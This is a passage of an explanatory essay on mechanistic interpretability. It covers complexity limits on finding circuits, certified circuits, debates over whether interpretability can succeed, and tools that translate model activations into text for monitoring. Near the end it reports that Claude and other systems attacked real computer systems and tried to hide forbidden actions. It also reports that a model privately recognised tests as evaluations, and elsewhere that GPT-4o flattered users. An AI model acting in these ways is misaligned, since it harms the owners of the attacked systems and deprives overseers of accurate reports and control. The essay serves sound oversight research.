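For every entry except those marked P or "open", no known method is fast on every network. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help either, since Adolfi and colleagues rule out five kinds of approximation for the first two queries. They also show that finding the smallest set of an applicant's features that guarantees a decision is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

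They had proved the first of these results a year earlier, in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024). The proof starts from a list of people and who knows whom. Determining whether the list contains a group of *k* people who all know each other is a well-known hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a small enough sufficient circuit exists exactly when there is such a group. For a group of three, the circuit needs eight neurons: three for the people, three for the pairs and the two extra ones. A fast way of finding small circuits in every network would therefore also find these groups quickly, which almost no computer scientist believes is possible.

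The last query in the table is easy because its conditions are weak. A "quasi-minimal" circuit reproduces the answer and contains at least one neuron whose deletion would change it, but it may also contain any number of unnecessary neurons. To find one, a computer can list the neurons and test the network with different numbers of them deleted from the top of the list. The whole network gives the answer and the empty one doesn't, so at some point deleting one more neuron must change the answer. By halving the range each time, the computer can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. But by this definition the whole loan network is a quasi-minimal circuit for the refusal, since deleting *a* would change the decision.

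Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing methods. One popular method removes a component whenever doing so barely affects the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard queries but well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can look convincing on the test data and still contain superfluous parts or fail on other inputs.

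As with other hardness results, the proofs are about the hardest networks of a given kind to analyze. Trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this.

### Circuits with guarantees

A computer can also prove that a circuit works, if the network is small and the claim is limited. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network to a copy of the proposed circuit and feed both the same input. A verifier checks that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The proof covers every input within a small distance of chosen images, including untested ones.

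The tests used small networks that recognise images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. Circuits found by the usual method, which tests them on sample images, held up across the whole neighbourhood only 10 to 47 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits always held up and were only slightly larger, with 7 to 30 components on average. Finding a circuit took less than a second with the usual method, but between 3 and 50 minutes with proofs.

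Fixing deleted neurons at zero is arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee requires the circuit to give the right output for any values of the deleted neurons that a realistic input could produce. In the loan network, the output neuron alone no longer counts as a circuit for the refusal, because the applicant would get the loan if *b* were 1. The circuit must also keep *b* and the neuron that controls it, *a*. It now includes the neurons that register the missed payment and the new account.

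The two guarantees can also make the search more reliable. Without them, removing neurons one at a time can stop too early, because a circuit that fails may work again after another deletion, as the loan network does when *b* is removed after *a*. Hadad and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this can't happen. The search then ends with a circuit from which no more neurons can be removed, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network.

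Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that the verifiers can't yet handle the largest modern networks, but they expect their method to extend to larger networks as verifiers improve. Even then, a certified circuit is only a list of parts with a guarantee about their output, and somebody still has to work out what the parts do.

### Can people understand what they find?

The hardness results concern finding a circuit, but a researcher who had the right one might still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, it holds that people can understand everything important to how a network behaves, provided the network has learned general patterns rather than memorised its data. The weak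 form is the same, but with "most things" in place of "everything". People may need time, good explanations and tools to reach this understanding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from what counts as a faithful explanation. An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still describe the wrong process, as the schoolbook account of addition does. They want each step of the explanation to match a step in the network. That requires naming the concepts the network uses at each step, some of which may have no translation into human terms. If a network relies heavily on what they call "alien concepts", researchers could know every weight and circuit and still be unable to explain it to anyone. This is why they say that interpretability fails without at least the weak form of the principle.

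They offer no argument that the principle is true and ask others to state it more precisely and try to prove it. For now the evidence comes from looking at networks, and recent findings are encouraging. For years many researchers thought single neurons were hopeless to interpret. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the usual theory was that a neuron represents several unrelated concepts when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata now attributes much of this overlap to flaws in that network's design. With ordinary design improvements, at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret.

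*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can describe a language model's neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons respond and what they add to the model's output. One neuron responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

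This makes the weak form of the principle more plausible, but people may still fail to follow how millions of contributions combine into one decision.

### Is a complete explanation worth pursuing?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that researchers should expect mechanistic interpretability to fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, whereas an explanation people can hold in mind might be a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture how the model works, they argue, the model could have been far smaller. A summary also leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

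This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, such as adding two numbers, because that behaviour uses only a small part of what the weights contain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, and those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to break a network's activity into separate concepts, but it detected harmful requests less well than a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, which they say already lets researchers make models more honest without knowing the mechanism.

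Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that these networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect and rerun them at will. He also disputes that interpretability research has a poor record. The discovery of "induction heads", parts of a network that continue repeated patterns, led to better model designs, and studies of how networks keep track of word order helped make it possible for models to read very long texts.

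But Potts concedes that interpretability has done little for safety so far. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed circuit analysis to find the cause or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to fail eventually. So the two sides disagree about how much to spend on interpretability research, though they largely agree about what works today.

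Anthropic, long the best-known advocate of the ambitious version of interpretability, announced in December 2026 that it had changed course over the previous year. Its interpretability team had aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how those components interact. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was turning out to be feasible.

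Part of the reason was that investigators urgently needed to know why Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. They couldn't wait for a complete theory or rely on the models' written reasoning for the answer.

### Translating activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. A language model's state at each point in its computation is a long list of numbers. The method trains one copy of the model to turn these numbers into a written description and a second copy to turn the description back into numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the model's state.

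Anthropic used the translator to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests the translations indicated that the model was treating the situation as an evaluation, although its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods.

These translations are post hoc explanations that a separate method produces after training, and they are not guaranteed to be faithful. Unlike a self-explanation, they start from the model's internal state, so they can reveal things that its written reasoning leaves out. They can also be tested in a way that most explanations can't, by measuring how well the description reproduces the original numbers.

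But that test doesn't check every statement in the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness or even readability. A translation might read "the applicant missed a payment in March" when the model's state contains only the missed payment. If the second copy doesn't use the month, the training doesn't penalize the invented detail. Other translation tools make mistakes too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one that reads out the concepts a model represents, partly by filtering out spurious words. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activity into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

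A correct translation can also mislead about the cause of a decision. A model's state may contain the applicant's age even if the age has no effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count a pattern of activity as representing something only if the model uses that information, meaning that removing it changes what the model does. If a bank found a missed payment in the translation, it would still have to change the payment record and run the model again before telling the applicant that the missed payment was why it refused the loan.
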